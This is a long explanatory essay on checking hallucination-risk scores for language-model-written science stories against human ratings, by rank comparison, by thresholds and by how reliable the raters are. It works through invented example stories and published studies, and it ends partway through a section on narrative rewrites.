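# Checking hallucination-risk scores against human ratings by rank and relative comparison

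## What a story-level risk score is and what it is compared with

A hallucination-risk score is a number that a program gives to a text written by a language model to indicate how likely the text is to contain made-up content, or how much it contains. Some scores apply to a single sentence and others to a whole text. Science stories, which retell a research paper for a chosen audience, need a whole-text score. In *SciTeller*, Argese, Sillano and colleagues describe a system that writes such stories. They define a story as a structured, medium-length narrative that reorganises a paper's content for particular readers and puts accessibility and engagement ahead of compression. A story is harder to score than a summary because it may add things, while a summary only has to shorten the paper.

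Many story-level risk scores have no threshold separating acceptable stories from unacceptable ones. We may only be able to say safely that a story scoring 0.36 ranks above one scoring 0.31. The obvious way to check such scores is to have people rate the same stories and see whether the two rankings agree.

### Source and world

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that every evaluation should specify what counts as true, which part of that the model can access, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. In their example, a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, but a model asked where Holmes lives answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher in open-domain question answering might not, because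 it is true.

A hallucination is content in a generated text that its source does not support and its task does not allow. For a science story, the source is the paper. *Hallucination or Creativity* (Argese, Lisena and Troncy, 2026) quotes a story that illustrates both conditions. The story compares HERMES, a framework for medical image segmentation (marking out structures in a scan), to Hermes, the swift messenger of the Greek gods. The model added this comparison, but the task allows it because SciTeller's instructions for a general audience are to include one or two relatable examples or analogies. The same story also expands the abbreviation FM as "flash memory", when it stands for foundation models, large models that people adapt to many tasks. The instructions to write accessibly do not allow this error, so it is a hallucination.

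Whether a story is faithful to its paper is separate from whether it is true. If the story added that a certain hospital now uses HERMES, and the paper never mentions the hospital, the sentence would be unfaithful even if it were true. If the paper itself contained a wrong accuracy figure, a story that repeated the figure would be faithful but false. *Factored Verification* (George and Stuhlmüller, 2023) applies the same rule to summaries of academic papers, counting a claim as hallucinated if the supplied source does not support it, even if another source would.

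Researchers disagree about claims that the source neither confirms nor denies. Liu and colleagues say a text contains a hallucination only if one of its claims is false according to the chosen reference, and that a claim nobody can evaluate should not automatically count as one. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is stricter and treats anything the source does not entail as a violation. If the paper is the only reference, the hospital sentence passes the looser test and fails the stricter one. It is a hallucination under the definition above, unless the task asked for that kind of outside background.

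### Four ways to get a score

The simplest of the usual methods counts names. Argese, Lisena and Troncy use spaCy, a language-processing library, to extract the names of people and organisations from the paper and the story. The risk is the number of names found only in the story, divided by the number of names in the story. If a story has eight names and two are missing from the paper, the risk is 2/8 = 0.25. They chose people and organisations because invented authors and affiliations were the most frequent hallucinations in the stories they inspected. The count therefore ignores other terms, such as "flash memory".

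Entailment checks look at what the text asserts. A source entails a claim if anyone who accepts the source has to accept the claim. Yu and colleagues built their checker for answers written from retrieved documents. A language model splits the answer into self-contained claims and compares each one with short overlapping chunks of the source, then with the whole source. The checker labels each claim as entailed, contradicted or baseless. In their worked example, an answer about the rules of a free trial contains five claims, of which two are entailed, two contradicted and one baseless. One of the entailed claims looked baseless in every chunk because no single chunk contained all the evidence for it. This problem is likely to be common in stories, since one sentence can condense a whole section of a paper.

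A third approach measures how stable a model's answers are, without using the source. *FactSelfCheck* (Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) has a model answer the same request several times and breaks the answers into facts of the form "Robert Smith, member of, The Cure". In one version of the method, a fact's score is the share of repeat answers that lack it, so a fact present in seven of ten gets 0.3. The method assumes that made-up facts tend to vary more between a model's answers than facts it has learned. Its weakness is that an error the model makes every time gets a score of 0, while a good analogy that appears only once gets a score near 1.

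Argese, Lisena and Troncy describe a related procedure, which rewrites a passage several times and checks for concepts that vanish or change, and they attribute it to MIRAGE. However, *MIRAGE* (Vendeville, Ermakova and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source Python library that re-implements existing hallucination metrics with standard inputs and outputs. The paper names FactCC, QAGS, FEQA and FactAcc, and none of these works by rewriting. QAGS and FEQA, for example, turn a summary into questions and check them against the source. A "MIRAGE score" is therefore hard to interpret without the name of the metric behind it.

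The last common method is to give a language model the full paper and the story and ask it to judge how faithful the story is, and perhaps to list the errors. Unlike a count of names, this method can handle paraphrase, but models differ in how readily they find fault. *EJAI* (2026), a project on data centres and environmental justice, gave two models the same 185 claims. GPT-4o marked 3.8% of them as unsupported and the newer GPT-6-Astra marked 13.5%. Human raters, with two labels per claim, marked 9.5%. The wording of the prompt also matters, and *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) tuned its prompt against 540 hand-labelled texts.

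### From sentences to a story

Several of these methods score each name, claim or sentence separately. There are three common rules for combining those scores into one number for the story. Here p₁, p₂, … pₙ are the scores of a story's n sentences, and each is treated for now as the probability that the sentence is hallucinated.

- Mean: (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n
- Maximum: the largest of the p's
- At least one error: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), if the sentences are independent

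All three ways of combining scores are in use. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) averages the claim scores to get the response score. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) includes a score that depends only on the worst-supported sentence, which amounts to taking the maximum. George and Stuhlmüller multiply the probabilities that the separate claims are correct, and one minus that product is the chance of at least one error.

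If a story has 20 independent sentences, each with a score of 0.05, the mean and maximum are both 0.05, and the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64. With 40 such sentences, the mean and maximum are still 0.05, but the chance of at least one error rises to about 0.87.

The choice of rule can also change which of two stories ranks as riskier. Suppose a second 20-sentence story has nineteen sentences that score 0 and one that scores 0.60. It is safer than the first story by the mean (0.03 against 0.05) and slightly safer by the chance of at least one error (0.60 against 0.64), but far riskier by the maximum (0.60 against 0.05).

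The 0.64 depends heavily on the assumption that errors in different sentences are independent, which George and Stuhlmüller make "for simplicity". If a story's sentences were always either all wrong or all right, the chance of at least one error would be 0.05. If every story had exactly one wrong sentence, equally likely to be any of the twenty, the chance would be 1. In both cases, each sentence has the same 0.05 chance of being wrong.

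Real errors probably cluster. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) altered parts of long outputs during generation and found that earlier errors led to later ones. Their tasks, such as matrix multiplication, each had a single correct answer, unlike storytelling. Still, a model that misreads an abbreviation early in a story can easily carry the mistake through to the end. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) raises a similar objection about single tokens, the word fragments that a model writes one at a time. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong and errors are independent, there is only a 37% chance that 100 tokens are all correct. The paper argues that errors are concentrated in a small number of key tokens, so long outputs fare much better than this.

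False alarms add up in the same way. A checker that wrongly flags 5% of sound sentences, independently, will flag at least one sentence in 64% of flawless 20-sentence stories. Current checkers may well have a higher false-alarm rate. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared language-model judges with a human annotator on 492 summary sentences. The most accurate judge disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the benchmark, and the least accurate on up to 29%. Those figures include missed errors as well as false alarms, so they can't be used directly as false-alarm rates in the formula.

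A score is not wrong merely because it rises with story length. Longer stories have more room for mistakes, and *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that hallucinated responses tend to be longer than sound ones. But arithmetic can't show whether a reader would rate two mistakes in forty sentences as worse than one in twenty.

So two scores of 0.25 may measure different things. One can mean that a quarter of the names are missing from the paper, and another that the worst sentence has a one-in-four chance of being unsupported. A third can estimate the probability that the text contains any hallucination, which is how *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs* (2024) defines its score. The first is a proportion, and the other two are probabilities of different events.

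A score called a "risk" may not be a probability. *HaRiM+* (Son, Park and colleagues, 2022) computes a "hallucination risk" by averaging (1 − p)(1 − (p − q)) over the tokens of a summary, where p is the probability that a summarisation model gives the token when it has the source, and q is the probability without it. A token with p = 0.2 and q = 0.7 contributes 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, which is too high to be a probability.

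Some scores fall as the expected hallucination rises. On the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, listed in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, 0 indicates hallucination and 1 indicates factual consistency. Argese, Lisena and Troncy likewise report 1 minus the share of unsupported names. Subtracting such a score from 1 makes a higher value mean more expected hallucination.

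These differences matter less when the scores are only used to rank stories. Amit and colleagues point out that a score used for ranking can take any real value, while a test of calibration (whether stories scored 0.3 turn out hallucinated about 30% of the time) needs a number between 0 and 1 that can be read as a probability. A share of names or a judge's verdict can therefore be used in a ranking test unchanged.

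### Ten stories and their ratings

The risk score is compared with a human rating, which here is a person's judgment of how hallucinated a story is, from 1 (none) to 5 (severe). Raters sometimes disagree, but for now each story has a single rating. The ten stories below and all their numbers are invented to make the calculations concrete.

| Story | Risk score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12 | 1 |
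| B | 0.18 | 2 |
| C | 0.22 | 1 |
| D | 0.25 | 3 |
| E | 0.31 | 2 |
| F | 0.36 | 2 |
| G | 0.41 | 4 |
| H | 0.48 | 3 |
| I | 0.55 | 5 |
| J | 0.71 | 3 |

The stories are in order from lowest to highest score, and the ratings also rise, though unevenly. Story D has a lower score than E and F but a worse rating than either. Story J has the highest score but a middling rating of 3, while Story I has the worst rating. Some stories have the same rating despite their different scores: A and C share one rating, and B, E and F share another.

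For real stories, even this much agreement cannot be assumed. In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested six sets of hallucination metrics and found that they often fail to align with human judgments. Argese, Lisena and Troncy left testing their own story metric against human judgment to future work. The test for any such score, and for the ten invented ones, is whether it orders the stories as people do.

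## Why a fixed threshold may be wrong for such a score

A simpler test than comparing rankings would be to set an absolute threshold, say 0.5, count any story above it as hallucinated, however other stories score, and check how often people agree. Spam filters use thresholds like this, and an editor deciding whether to publish a story would find a yes or no more useful than a place in a ranking.

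The argument against thresholds for whole-story risk scores has five premises:

- The numbers on the scale are arbitrary unless someone has calibrated them.
- A story's score depends on its length and on the rule for combining sentence scores.
- The error rates at a given cut-off change with the genre and the audience.
- People judge severity by degrees, with no natural break between acceptable and unacceptable.
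- The best cut-off depends on the costs of missed hallucinations and false alarms.

Each of these has a good objection, and most of the objections come down to choosing the threshold more carefully.

### An arbitrary scale

An editor might want to catch the invented stories that people rated 3 or more, which are D, G, H, I and J. A cut-off of 0.5 flags only I and J. Squaring every score lowers I from 0.55 to 0.30 and J from 0.71 to just over 0.50, so the same cut-off then flags only J. The order of the stories doesn't change, so any measure based on order alone gives the same result.

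Real detectors use scales that differ as much as the original and squared scores do. Chen, Mahmood and Dras (2026), in *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?*, found best cut-offs of 0.26, 0.53, 0.76 and 0.80 for four detectors that score how well a statement matches a video. *RODS* (2025) reports good results with a cut-off of 0.09 for a detector of flaws in generated images of faces. A fixed cut-off of 0.5 would have been close to only one of these five values.

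However, the cut-off can move with the scale. After the squaring, a cut-off of 0.25 flags I and J, as 0.5 did before. Similarly, the threshold for a fever is about 38 degrees Celsius or 100.4 degrees Fahrenheit. So the premise only shows that a number like 0.5 can't be relied on until someone has checked it against labelled examples. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of how researchers test hallucination detectors, notes that scores based on a model's uncertainty typically need this kind of calibration. It recommends reporting the calibration procedure and the aggregation rule along with the final score when comparing detectors.

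Calibration, however, requires human labels, and these must be yes or no because a probability has to be the probability of some event. Someone therefore has to decide what counts as a hallucinated story before the score has an absolute meaning.

### Length and aggregation

In the earlier example, each sentence in a story has an independent 5% chance of being hallucinated, and the story's score is the chance of at least one error. A 13-sentence story scores 0.49 and a 14-sentence story scores 0.51. A cut-off of 0.5 therefore flags every story with 14 or more sentences and passes every shorter one, although their sentences are equally reliable. If the score is instead the mean of the sentence probabilities, every story scores 0.05 and the same cut-off flags none of them.

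A defender of thresholds can say that the first score works as it should, since longer texts are riskier. On a dataset with widely varying response lengths, *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) found a hallucination rate of 0.27 in the shortest fifth of one model's responses and 0.85 in the longest fifth. *HalluCXR* (2026), which tested models that answer questions about chest X-rays, found a rate of 97.3% in the longest fifth. The rate did not rise steadily with length. It was 59.1% in the shortest fifth, because one model produced many short, bad answers, and 34.6% in the next. *The Illusion of Progress* reports that length alone often detects hallucinations as well as more sophisticated methods do. If an editor wants to know whether a story contains any error at all, a score that ignored length would lose useful information.

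A fixed threshold is harder to defend when the score doesn't track response length. The study of uncertainty estimators found no consistent relation between the scores it tested and response length, even though the hallucination rate rose steeply with length. A score of 0.3 could then indicate a low risk in a short response and a high risk in a long one. A single cut-off would pass too many long responses that contain hallucinations, flag too many short ones that don't, or both. A team with enough labelled stories in each length range could fix this by fitting a separate cut-off for each range.

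The choice of aggregation rule can hurt a score's performance even more. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) scores a response by its least confident pair of neighbouring words, and compares ways of averaging the confidence within a pair. It reports AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated response gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen sound one; guessing would give 50%. On short question-answering tasks, the choice of average changed AUROC by at most 0.34 percentage points. On a set of longer responses, the ordinary average reached 58.7%, while the geometric and harmonic averages stayed below 39%. A long response has many word pairs, so one oddly improbable word can easily decide its score under those two rules.

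An AUROC below 50% means that hallucinated responses usually score *lower* than sound ones. Replacing the threshold with a ranking would not help, because the ranking is wrong.

### Genre and audience

*SciTeller*'s instructions encourage analogies in stories for the general public and call for datasets, metrics and engineering trade-offs in stories for engineers. This difference affects a score that measures the share of unsupported names in a story. A story for the public might contain three names, one of which is Netflix, because the writer compared the system to film recommendations. The paper never mentions Netflix, so the story scores 1/3, or 0.33. A story for engineers might contain twenty names, four of them fabricated, and score 4/20, or 0.20. A cut-off of 0.25 would flag the story with the harmless analogy and pass the one with four fabricated names.

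One answer is to set a cut-off for each audience. *SciTeller* gives writing guidance for seven audiences. Chen and colleagues used 100 labelled items to fit their cut-offs. If each audience needed as many, people would have to rate 700 stories, and repeat the work for each new genre. That would be laborious but feasible.

The share of bad texts also varies between settings. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested 600 responses from four small language models and found that hallucination rates differed 37-fold between the three subject areas. Suppose a detector catches 80% of bad texts and wrongly flags 20% of good ones, which are roughly the rates that *RODS* reports at its 0.09 cut-off. If half of all texts are bad, 80% of the flagged texts are bad, but if only one in twenty is bad, that share falls to about 17%. An editor should therefore react very differently to a flag in these two settings,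 even with the same detector and cut-off.

Even the 80% and 20% may vary with the kind of statement. Owl-Con, one of the detectors that Chen and colleagues tested, used the same fixed cut-off for every kind. It accepted true statements 12 percentage points more often when they concerned actions, the order of events or camera movement than when they concerned objects and their properties. It also rejected false ones 33 points less often, so the cut-off was in effect stricter for statements about objects.

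Some detectors fail in new settings in ways that changing the cut-off cannot fix. In Cherif's tests, three of six methods gave higher hallucination scores to correct responses than to wrong ones. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) tested detectors that read signals inside a model. When trained in one subject area and tested in others, some did worse than chance. The paper concludes that each new area needs its own labels and a retrained classifier. These results suggest that neither a ranking nor a threshold should be assumed to transfer. Cherif's models had only 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, though, so the reversals may not occur with larger ones.

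### Degrees of severity and the cost of mistakes

Human ratings from 1 to 5 have no obvious point at which a story counts as hallucinated. On the ten invented stories, a risk-score cut-off of 0.40 flags G, H, I and J. If "hallucinated" means a rating of 3 or more, the cut-off works well, missing only D. If it means 4 or more, only G and I qualify, so the flags on H and J are false alarms. If it means anything above 1, the cut-off misses B, D, E and F.

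There is arguably one natural threshold, between no hallucination and some. For a story about drug doses, a single invented number may be enough to reject it. But this threshold would put a story with one misspelt affiliation in the same class as a story with fabricated results. For most purposes the threshold has to be higher, and someone has to choose it and defend the choice, because data alone can't determine where it should be. A chosen threshold can still be reasonable, since exams have pass marks even though knowledge comes in degrees.

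The choice should depend on what mistakes cost. If stories rated 3 or more are the ones to catch, the options for the ten stories look like this:

| Cut-off | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | none | E, F |
| 0.40 | D | none |
| 0.50 | D, G, H | none |

Of the three thresholds, 0.40 is best if a miss is as bad as a false alarm, 0.24 is better if a miss is more than twice as bad, and 0.50 is never the best.

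With a calibrated score there is a general formula. Let p be the probability that a story is hallucinated, M the cost of missing a hallucinated story and F the cost of flagging a sound one. Passing the story has an expected cost of pM, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. Flagging is cheaper when

p > F / (F + M).

The cut-off is 0.5 if a missed hallucination and a false alarm are equally harmful, and 0.1 if the miss is nine times as harmful. *RODS* makes the same point informally when it suggests a lower threshold for medical imaging, where a missed hallucination can do more harm.

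This premise is true, but I think it supports the other side at least as much. It rules out a universal threshold supplied with the score, because a hospital and a children's magazine should use different ones. It also depends on each of them being able to choose a sensible threshold once it knows how serious its errors would be.

### The search for a detector for StoryScore

Argese, Lisena and Troncy encountered the threshold problem while building StoryScore, a composite score from 0 to 1 for the quality of science stories. They wanted one component to measure hallucination, so they ran several detectors on the same generated stories and checked the results by hand. They give no error counts, so the comparison shows what kinds of mistakes each detector makes but not how often it makes them.

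| Detector | What it flags | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Capitalised words | Any capitalised word missing from the paper | Flags abbreviations, plurals and capitals used for emphasis |
| spaCy names | People and organisations missing from the paper | Misses wrong scientific claims and invented datasets |
| Rewriting (attributed to MIRAGE) | Ideas that vanish or change across rewrites | Flags analogies and plain-language rephrasing |
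| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | Errors the model finds when given the paper and the story | Misses some invented affiliations and flags names that are in the paper |
| GPT 5.1 as judge | The same | Closer to human judgment, but flags harmless background |
| Hybrid | Technical terms with no close match in the paper | Flags sound analogies and misses real errors |

Only the hybrid detector has an explicit threshold. It first picks out capitalised words, acronyms and numbers from the story. For each, it uses a small language model to find the sentences in the paper that are most similar in meaning. It then flags the term if none of those sentences contains it and the similarity is below a set value.

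In the HERMES story, this detector wrongly flagged the analogy with the Greek god and missed the "flash memory" error. Raising the similarity threshold makes the detector flag more terms, so it may catch more errors but will also flag more analogies. Argese, Lisena and Troncy tried to tune the threshold but found no stable setting, so they left the hybrid detector out of StoryScore.

Every detector involves a trade-off of this kind, so the trade-off alone can't explain the failure. More likely, similarity is the wrong thing to measure. The analogy about a Greek god resembles nothing in a paper on medical image segmentation, while the erroneous "flash memory (FM)-based segmentation" resembles much of it. If the analogy has the lower similarity, no threshold can flag the error and pass the analogy. The detector might even miss the error at every threshold, because "flash memory" is in lower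 case and the detector may have checked only "FM", which the paper presumably contains. If this explanation is right, the detector scores the two passages in the wrong order, and a ranking based on those scores would be wrong too.

They chose the spaCy name count, which behaved consistently across papers, but gave it only 10% of the weight in StoryScore. The other 90% goes to features such as how much of the paper's vocabulary the story covers and whether the prompt has leaked into the text. A story whose names are all fabricated therefore loses only 0.1 and could in principle still score 0.9, so any StoryScore threshold would be a poor test for hallucination.

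The paper describes StoryScore as useful for comparing stories but insufficient for judging important aspects of their quality "in an absolute way". The evidence that it is useful for comparison is thin. The paper reports that changes in the score were consistent with the authors' own qualitative judgments, but it computes no correlation with human ratings. A poster by Argese and colleagues makes the stronger claim that StoryScore "strongly correlated" with qualitative assessment, but gives no coefficient.

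### The case for a yes-or-no test

Honovich and colleagues (2022), in their influential paper *TRUE*, argued instead for yes-or-no labels, because these are easier to standardise across tasks and match the common practice of filtering out bad texts. They gathered 11 datasets of summaries, dialogue and other texts, converted every human annotation to "consistent with the source" or "not consistent", and tested 12 automatic metrics. They also recommended their measure over correlations as easier to interpret and act on.

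They mainly criticized the use of correlations between systems' average scores and average human ratings. Such a correlation is weak evidence that a metric can judge a single text. Computing the correlation story by story avoids that criticism, but an editor still couldn't tell from it how many bad stories would get through.

Honovich and colleagues preferred the AUROC, partly because it evaluates metrics "without setting a specific decision threshold". With a rating of 3 or more as the dividing line, the ten invented stories form 25 pairs of one bad and one acceptable story. The bad story has the higher score in 23 of them, all except D against E and D against F, so the AUROC is 23/25, or 0.92. Squaring the scores doesn't change it. When Honovich and colleagues needed a threshold to report accuracy, they tuned a separate one for each dataset.

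So *TRUE* is an argument for dividing the human labels in two, which has its own drawback. One of its datasets, SummEval, had ratings from 1 to 5, with 5 the best. Honovich and colleagues counted a summary as consistent only if all the expert raters gave it a 5. A similar rule would put eight of the ten invented stories in the hallucinated class and treat B, rated 2, the same as I, rated 5.

The practical argument for thresholds is harder to answer, because an editor can't tell from a ranking whether even the best of ten stories is good enough to publish. All ten might be bad. The editor could do without a threshold by sending the two riskiest stories in each batch to a human checker, and this rule would pick out I and J on any scale. But the checker would have to read two stories even when the whole batch was good, and most of a bad batch would go through unchecked.

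An editor who needs a threshold can fit one on labelled stories, then test it unchanged on new ones. Chen and colleagues did this with VidHalLoc, their benchmark for video hallucination detectors. Each item pairs a true statement about a video with a false one that differs in a single detail. They chose each detector's threshold on 100 items and applied it unchanged to 800 others. A detector got an item right only if it accepted the true statement and rejected the false one.

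| Detector | Both right, 100 fitting items | Both right, 800 test items | True statement scored higher, test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMScore | 10.0% | 6.5% | 61.8% |
| PAC-S | 13.0% | 7.3% | 60.4% |
| Owl-Con | 38.0% | 33.1% | 70.3% |
| FIFA | 36.0% | 34.6% | 74.9% |

The last column gives half credit for ties, which matters for FIFA, because it gave both statements the same score in 28% of items.

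The threshold test is harder than the ranking test, so the gap between the last two columns doesn't by itself show that relative comparison is better. Guessing gets 50% on the ranking test but only 25% on the threshold test, because the detector has to judge both answers correctly. A detector that does so has also ranked them correctly, so the threshold result can never be higher than the ranking result.

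Still, at their cut-offs, EMScore and PAC-S did far worse than guessing. This happens when the two statements about a video get nearly the same score, so both usually fall on the same side of the cut-off. The detectors' scores seem to depend more on the video than on whether the statement is true. When Chen and colleagues pooled the statements from all the videos, the AUROC for both detectors was only about 53%, compared with 60% to 62% for pairs about the same video. Science stories could have the same problem if some papers lead to high scores whatever the writer does.

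A better detector would have improved the results much more than a better threshold. The results were already poor on the items used to fit the cut-offs, so keeping the cut-offs fixed was not the main cause. The task was possible, since Gemini-3-Flash, a general-purpose model that judged each statement directly, got both statements right in 83.6% of items.

### Moving the cut-off in a citation audit

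A threshold can also change which system looks best. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten language models for academic references and checked 69,557 of the references against three databases. Each reference got a match score from 0 to 100, with 60% of the weight on the title and 20% each on the authors and the year. The main analysis counted any reference scoring below 80 as hallucinated. Naser then repeated the analysis with a cut-off of 65.

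Every model's hallucination rate fell, but by very different amounts. GPT-5-nano's rate fell from 23.3% to 17.8%, and it dropped from second place to fifth. Llama4-maverick's rate fell from 33.5% to 11.8%, and it rose from fourth to second. Kimi-k2.5 dropped from sixth to last. The rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.758, where 1 means they match exactly and −1 means one reverses the other.

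Naser finds this reassuring and says that the top three and bottom two models are the same at either cut-off. The paper's table contradicts this, since GPT-5-nano drops out of the top three and llama4-scout rises from ninth to sixth. GPT-5-mini ranks first both times, so the overall result is broadly the same, but a reader choosing between the middle models would get different advice depending on the cut-off.

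The order changed because the models differ in how many of their references score between 65 and 79. Those references count as hallucinated under one cut-off and as real under the other. The match scores stayed the same, so a ranking of systems can depend on the threshold even when it looks purely relative.

The audit also shows that evidence can support one cut-off over another. Naser had a different language model, with web search, check 75 references from the disputed range, and it found that 71 were real. If that sample is representative, the stricter cut-off counts many real papers as hallucinations, and 65 is the better choice for estimating how often models invent references.

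### Unknown, untransferable or impossible

Someone who says that a score has no threshold may be making one of three very different claims: that nobody has found a threshold, that a threshold found on some stories fails on others, or that no threshold could work.

No threshold is known for StoryScore, because nobody has published a comparison with human ratings from which to derive one. This is a gap in the research and is little evidence about the score itself. Human ratings of a few hundred stories could be enough to fill it.

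The claim that no threshold *transfers* has better support, though the evidence comes from question answering, X-rays and video. To test it on science stories, one could fit a threshold on one group of papers or audiences, apply it unchanged to another group, and compare the result with that of a threshold fitted on the second group. If the second threshold does much better, the first failed to transfer. If both do badly, the cause is probably a weak score rather than the choice of threshold.

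The strongest claim, that no threshold could exist, is hard to reconcile with the view that the score ranks stories well. If a score ranked a set of stories exactly as their human ratings do, it would have an error-free cut-off for any dividing line on the rating scale. The ten invented stories have no error-free cut-off for ratings of 3 or more, but only because D scores below E and F. A cut-off of 0.40 still sorts nine of the ten correctly.

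A score can rank stories perfectly and still have no single cut-off that works, but only if the ranking is within separate groups. Suppose two stories about one paper score 0.1 and 0.2, two stories about another score 0.6 and 0.7, and only the higher-scoring story in each pair is hallucinated. The score ranks both pairs correctly, but any single cut-off misclassifies at least one story. Separate cut-offs of 0.15 and 0.65 classify all four correctly.

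## What human ratings measure and how reliable they are

Tests of rankings and tests of thresholds both treat human ratings as correct, but raters make mistakes and may not all be answering the same question.

### Four questions about a story

A researcher who wants to know how hallucinated a story is could ask a rater any of these:

- Does the story contain an error?
- How many errors does it contain?
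- How serious are they?
- Did the task warrant each departure from the source?

Suppose a paper reports that a new coating slows battery ageing over 500 charging cycles. An invented story about it for the general public compares the coating to a nightclub bouncer who lets some ions in and turns others away. In the story, the lead researcher watches the sun rise as the results come in, the battery "refuses to grow old", and the number of cycles is 400.

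The number is an error, and the bouncer is the kind of analogy requested. Raters could disagree about the other two departures. The sunrise is made up but harmless. "Refuses to grow old" could be a lively way to say that the battery ages slowly, or a false claim that it doesn't age at all. A rater could therefore count one to three errors in the story, and most raters would probably call them minor.

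Another story about the same paper might have no metaphors and get every number right, but say the coating stops batteries from catching fire, which the researchers never tested. That error is more serious than anything the metaphor-rich story gets wrong, even though the metaphor-rich story may contain more errors.

A checker that flags every statement the paper doesn't entail would flag four in the metaphor-rich story and one in the plain story. Its score would match a count of departures but rank the stories in the wrong order by severity. A count of unsupported names would be 0 for both stories, since neither adds a person or an organisation.

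The 1-to-5 ratings of the ten invented stories measure severity and depend on raters ignoring whatever the task allows. Argese and colleagues call for a new definition of hallucination that separates acceptable abstraction from factual distortion. Without clear instructions on cases like the sunrise, each rater has to make up their own rule.

Some graded ratings measure how many people report a hallucination. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) collected 19 to 22 usable judgments of each text and used the percentage that reported one. That percentage depends heavily on how noticeable an error is, so an obvious slip could score near 100% and a subtle but dangerous error near 0%. False alarms also raise it. When experts checked a sample of the passages annotators marked, slightly over half contained no error.

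Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on which automatic scores come closest to human judgments. In *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, they tested models that answer questions about images and compared four automatic measures with human judgments. They used both the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which measures how close a relationship is to a straight line, and a rank correlation.

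| Measure | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of the whole response, graded by a GPT model | 0.574 | 0.543 |
| Yes or no for the whole response | 0.521 | 0.521 |
| Share of claims that fail a largely rule-based check | 0.356 | 0.369 |
| Average severity of the claims, judged by a GPT model | 0.344 | 0.344 |

Zhou and colleagues suggest that people often judge severity by overall intuition, which is closer to graded scoring than to claim checking. But the yes-or-no measure did almost as well as the graded one, so the larger gap is between judging whole responses and judging claims. The human labels also appear to be yes-or-no, because the two correlations are identical for the yes-or-no measure, as they must be when both variables have only two values.

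If so, a simpler explanation is that the claim measures and the human ratings may capture different things. A yes-or-no rating of whether a response contains any error is the same whether one claim in ten is false or all ten are, but the share of failed claims differs. The claim measures might agree better with ratings of how much of a response is wrong.

### Errors that careful raters miss

Even judging whether a text contains any error can be hard. For *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) had language models write three summaries of each of 32 short stories that amateur writers had posted on Reddit. They asked annotators whether the information in each summary was consistent with the story, and told them to ignore commentary on the story's themes.

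Three annotators labelled every sentence, and a summary counted as unfaithful if at least two of them marked the same sentence. They agreed very well, with a kappa of 0.85 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). By their labels, 63.5% of the 96 summaries were faithful.

Subbiah and colleagues then tried two other procedures. In one, three of the researchers labelled each summary as a whole, then discussed their disagreements until they settled on a label. Before this discussion, all three agreed on only 46% of the summaries. In the other, GPT-4 listed possible errors and three new annotators decided whether they were real. After reviewing the results and merging the three sets of labels, the researchers found that only 37.5% of the summaries were faithful.

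| Procedure | Unfaithful summaries caught, out of 60 | Faithful summaries rejected, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators, sentence by sentence | 35 | 0 |
| Authors, with discussion | 43 | 0 |
| Annotators with GPT-4's suggestions | 50 | 15 |

The merged labels accepted every error that either of the first two procedures found, so their false-alarm counts would be zero even if some of those errors weren't real. The total of 60 may also be too low, since all three procedures could have missed the same error.

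The missed errors could be large. In one story, a narrator who prays that a woman will be his valentine turns out to be planning to kill her and eat her heart. The summary describes someone who dreams of finding love on Valentine's Day. The sentence-by-sentence annotators missed this error, although it is obvious once someone points it out.

High agreement among raters doesn't show that their labels are correct. Three people who miss the same twist agree perfectly, and a larger group of similar readers might miss it too. Ratings also depend on who gives them. In an early trial of the same task, Amazon Mechanical Turk workers rated 97% of the summaries faithful, Upwork workers 64%, and the authors 45%.

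Incomplete labels can make an automatic checker look closer to human accuracy than it is. The best automatic method had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful summaries) of 67% against the first annotators' labels, close to the authors' 69%. Against the merged labels, the method scored 65% and the authors scored 86%, though the authors had an advantage because the merged set included their own labels.

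The models in that study are old, but newer work finds the same problem. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) re-examined 500 summaries that an existing dataset labelled as consistent with their sources. A language model suggested errors, people checked the suggestions, and 128 of the summaries turned out to contain inconsistencies. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), medical experts found errors in 65% of the sections of chatbot answers they reviewed, and in another 20% after reading other people's comments.

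Pointing out errors can also mislead raters, as the 15 wrongly rejected summaries show. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) reports that when human labels and language models disagreed, adjudicators usually sided with the models, especially when the models gave detailed reasons. The models may have noticed real errors, but a detailed explanation can be persuasive even when it is wrong.

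### Disputes over what a story may change

Raters may notice the same departure from the source and still disagree about whether the task warrants it. In *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026) had three language models rewrite about 2,000 news articles, both as summaries and as stories told by an assigned narrator, such as a victim, a perpetrator or a neutral observer. The two models that had not written a text then checked it for six kinds of distortion, such as leaving out who committed a harmful act.

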